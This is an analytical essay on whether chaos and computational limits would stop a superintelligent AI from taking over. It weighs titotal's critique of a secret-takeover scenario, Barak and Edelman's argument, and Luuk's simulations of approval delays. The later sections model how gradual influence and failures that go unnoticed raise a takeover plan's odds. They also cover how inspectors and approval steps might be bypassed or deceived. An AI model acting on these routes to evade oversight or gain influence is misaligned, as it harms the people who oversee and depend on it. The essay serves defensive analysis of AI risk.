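Missing data and people's reactions to AI also make human behavior harder to predict. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no system can predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has reliable data on people's moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that past records can't show how people will react to a powerful AI system that didn't exist when the records were made.

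Teachers, advertisers and confidence tricksters can influence people, and people can plan events such as weddings, even if brains are chaotic. The argument from chaos therefore needs limits. AI Impacts accepts this and gives three reasons why people are often predictable: the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time, chaotic parts may still have stable averages, and people can use their own brains as models of other people's. This last method may favour people over machines, although an AI trained on an enormous amount of human writing may have learned many of the same rules of thumb.

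Influencing a large group requires knowing only how its members respond on average. Suppose an advertiser shows one headline to 10,000 people and another to 10,000 others, and gets 300 clicks from the first group and 360 from the second. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The advertiser can keep the better headline and test it against a new one without knowing why any particular reader clicked.

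AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more general reply in the discussion under *The Power of Intelligence*, a copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay. He says users of an AI system that only answers questions would ask it for plans to solve problems, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and it would produce plans that don't rely on such predictions. People plan this way all the time, for example by leaving for the airport an hour early when they can't predict the traffic.

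Byrnes's reply shows that some workable plans don't depend on unpredictable events. It doesn't show that every goal can be reached by such a plan, and people are harder to plan around than traffic because they can resist on purpose. Heninger and Johnson make a good case that a machine could not control a particular person's every decision for years, but a system that only needs enough customers, voters or supporters has a much easier task.

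### Plans that have to work in secret

titotal's argument is about computing rather than chaos. It concerns a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI system secretly gets people to build an unfamiliar technology, which then kills everyone before they can react. titotal divided the plan into five steps and asked whether a system could work out each one with almost no experiments.

To titotal, fooling a few people in short exchanges seemed easy, but designing complicated, untested machinery and predicting its effects on billions of different people in different surroundings did not. As with the band gap, each step would add another uncertain approximation. titotal guessed there was a more than 99 percent chance that at least one step was too hard to calculate within practical limits, but did not conclude that every kind of AI takeover was impossible.

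A system that can't work out a step by calculation has to experiment, which takes time and may require buildings, staff and a cover story. Experimenting also leads to mistakes, any of which could reveal the plan. titotal thinks secrecy matters a great deal, because an AI that openly declared war would face people willing to shut down data centres and even power grids to survive.

Critics replied that a proof of intractability applies only to the method it describes. titotal had argued that an AI system could not work out an employee's password from a week of chat, but the critics pointed out that the system might instead look for a flaw in the software that checks the password. Attackers have broken ciphers by measuring how long a computer took to run them, which the ciphers' mathematical security proofs did not account for.

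titotal answered that some tasks really are impossible, and that a person whose plan has been refuted can't just say a superintelligence would think of something else. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who calls a takeover certain. It is less useful to someone designing defences, who has to worry about plans that nobody has described yet. Ruling out one plan reduces the danger by an amount that depends on how many others remain, and no one knows that number.

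Some plans may also need no new technology. Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at Pfizer, calls a system a "disaster waiting to happen" if it could already cause a catastrophe and has only a narrow barrier against misuse. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that great power can do harm even without much intelligence behind it. If people had already put AI systems in charge of weapons or vital infrastructure, those systems could do harm without most of the calculations that titotal considers impossible.

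### The value of long-range planning

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence helps most with problems of medium difficulty, and that beyond the prediction horizon, a brilliant planner has little advantage over an ordinary one.

They therefore expect AI to excel at short-term work, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, which people can judge on its own merits. They expect it to have much less of an advantage in setting a company's strategy for the next decade. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If strategy gains little from extra intelligence, the second firm should be able to compete. For the same reason, they say, a hostile AI with long-term goals would have to beat people who have the help of powerful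 short-term AI.

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on military entrance tests as evidence. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, mayors 0.6, and doctors 1.2. They argue that if long-range planning depended mainly on this kind of intelligence, leaders would come from the very top of the range.

The data only weakly support such a large claim. Leaders also need charisma, experience and luck, and companies don't always choose the best person. In the same table, scores rise with company size, from 0.4 for chief executives with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest group, which suggests that intelligence helps at least a little. The Swedish men also differed from each other far less than a superintelligence would differ from all of them.

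AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of each further gain in intelligence. But it argues that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is still hard, and that people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. It concludes that the gap between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than expected but is unlikely to be close to zero, even if people have AI helpers.

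Some long-term plans can work without detailed forecasts because they build up resources that are useful in many possible futures. A family can save money without predicting next year's share prices, and a company can collect patents, factories and skilled staff without knowing what its market will look like in ten years. Critics of Barak and Edelman point out that wealth and technology have grown for centuries, while weather keeps returning to its averages. One reader of their essay added that an AI system needs only one long-range plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to explain why every such plan fails.

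### Doing better than an opponent

In a contest, a forecaster gains from being less wrong than the other side. In June 1944, Allied forecasters expected a short break in the storms over the English Channel that German forecasters, who had fewer weather reports from the Atlantic, did not expect. The Allied forecast reached little more than a day ahead, well within the limits set by chaos, and it helped the Allies land in Normandy by surprise.

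*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a person who plays chess against the program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Stockfish can win without having solved chess because it only has to play better than its opponent.

Chess has no dice and no hidden information, so the stronger player wins much more reliably than in business or war. Luck also matters less over many rounds. A trader who wins 51 percent of independent even-money bets is ahead only slightly more than half the time after 100 bets, but about 98 percent of the time after 10,000. A small advantage in prediction can therefore become nearly certain success if the system can repeat the contest many times and survive its losses.

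AI helpers should narrow the advantage, as Barak and Edelman say, but chess shows that a human partner may stop being useful. They note that teams of people and programs could beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since programs became much stronger, presumably because the people no longer added anything. Their argument also depends on the helpers being trustworthy, because adding more AI systems to protect people won't help if those systems share the attacker's goals.

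### One attempt or many

How much these limits matter depends heavily on whether a system must carry out a single plan that works the first time, with no feedback, or can gain influence gradually and see the results of each step. An AI system could do the latter by advising companies, winning more clients when its advice turns out well and slowly taking over more of their decisions.

| Limit | Single plan without feedback | Gradual influence with feedback |
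|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Has to reach the end of the plan | Has to reach the next correction |
| Sensors | Need to supply every important fact beforehand | Need to show the results of each step |
| Computing | Has to replace all testing | Can be combined with trial and error |
| Hardware | Has to be ready and work without a trial | Can start small and grow |
| Discovery | Mainly a risk during preparation | A risk throughout, especially after failures |

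Chaos and intractability protect people most when a dangerous AI relies on a single plan. If the plan has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working, it succeeds only 35 percent of the time. At 50 percent per step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

Trial and error improves these odds enormously if nobody notices the failures. Suppose the system can repeat a failed step until it works, but people stop the whole plan as soon as they notice a failure. If a step works with probability *p* and people notice a failure with probability *d*, the chance of getting past that step is

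*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

For ten steps, this gives:

| Failures that people notice | Success if each try works 90% of the time | Success if each try works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 0.1% |
| Half | 58% | 2% |
| One in ten | 90% | 39% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The numbers are invented, and real failures can do permanent damage even if nobody sees them. But the table shows that titotal's argument depends heavily on people discovering failures, because forcing a system to experiment provides little protection if they miss nine out of ten.

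A system that influences the world gradually faces fewer of the physical limits. Its forecasts need to last only until its next correction, as with the nudged pinball. By the earlier estimates, matching a large team of experts would take about 15 megawatts, which existing data centres can supply. The system's main limits are how fast the world responds and how much authority people are willing to give it. It also has to keep its access to make corrections.

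One participant in the discussion under *The Power of Intelligence* argues that opponents who react quickly can cancel a small push with much less intelligence than it took to plan. This helps people who are paying attention and want to resist. It helps the companies with the AI adviser less, because they can see everything it does, but each step looks like good advice, so they have no reason to undo it.

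### What this suggests for defence

Defenders could try to keep dangerous systems dependent on slow trial and error. Luuk modelled how much intelligence would then help. In his simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses an idea to test. It picks the best one available with probability β and otherwise chooses at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are productive, each test succeeds with probability

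β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose one idea in ten is productive, each test takes a month and a project needs 30 successes in sequence. An agent with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19 percent of its tests and needs about 13 years. An agent with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91 percent and needs 33 months, while one that always chooses correctly still needs 30 months.

That minimum comes from Luuk's assumption that every agent takes the same time over a test. A cleverer researcher might design quicker tests, run several at once or learn more from each. Reasoning and simulation can also replace some experiments, but not all. Luuk's example is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. He describes his simulation as an illustration rather than a model of real AI systems, and he accepts that software experiments can run very fast. In his simulations, the perfect agent finished about a hundred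 times sooner in the digital setting than in the physical one.

Luuk therefore recommends physical keys, approval by several people and other deliberate delays for critical digital actions. When he added ten approval steps to the digital simulation, the highly intelligent agent still finished first, but its advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. If approval takes 30 days, an agent that needs one day for the work finishes in 31 days, and one that needs 100 finishes in 130. The delay gives people time to examine a request, but it protects them only if they can recognize a harmful one and the requester can't bypass the approval system.

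Keeping dangerous technical knowledge away from AI systems, which Luuk also recommends, would force them to rediscover it. His simulations support the idea, but it fails for knowledge that is already public or that a system can steal. titotal suggests watching for suspicious experiments, which would add the detection that the second table shows is essential. Both measures are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

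The evidence for monitoring large hardware projects is stronger. Chip factories take years to build, large transformers take years to be delivered, and satellite images sharp enough for counting cars can easily show a gigawatt data centre under construction. Inspectors would therefore have a long warning of any plan that needed a hundred times today's computing power, unless automated factories became as fast as Binder thinks possible. But they would miss a system that runs on existing chips, and they would learn little about what a new data centre was for.

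Restricting access to sensor data would make it harder to find and follow particular people. This matters because a rich government could already afford to have AI inspect every camera in a country. Withholding the results of a system's actions from it might also slow gradual influence, just as an advertiser who never sees the click counts can't tell which headline works. But nobody has tested either measure against a very capable AI system, and nobody can take back data that companies have already sold or leaked. Broad restrictions would also harm useful work, including medicine and weather forecasting.

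Another possibility, suggested in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is to limit how far ahead AI systems plan, what they know and which actions they may take. Barak and Edelman favour AI with short-term goals for similar reasons, and think it could help people write software with mathematical proofs of security. Such proofs have the same weakness as titotal's argument, because an attacker may find something they left out, such as a hardware fault.

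Richens and colleagues provide some theoretical support for short horizons. They proved that an agent can be perfect at getting the result it wants from its next action without having learned any world model. But such an agent is far more limited than most customers want, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to build agents that can handle long projects.

Defenders can also use unpredictability. If an inspector rolls dice each morning to choose which of 100 data centres to visit, even a perfect understanding of the inspector's mind won't reveal the choice in advance. A system could still try to deceive the inspector after the visit begins.
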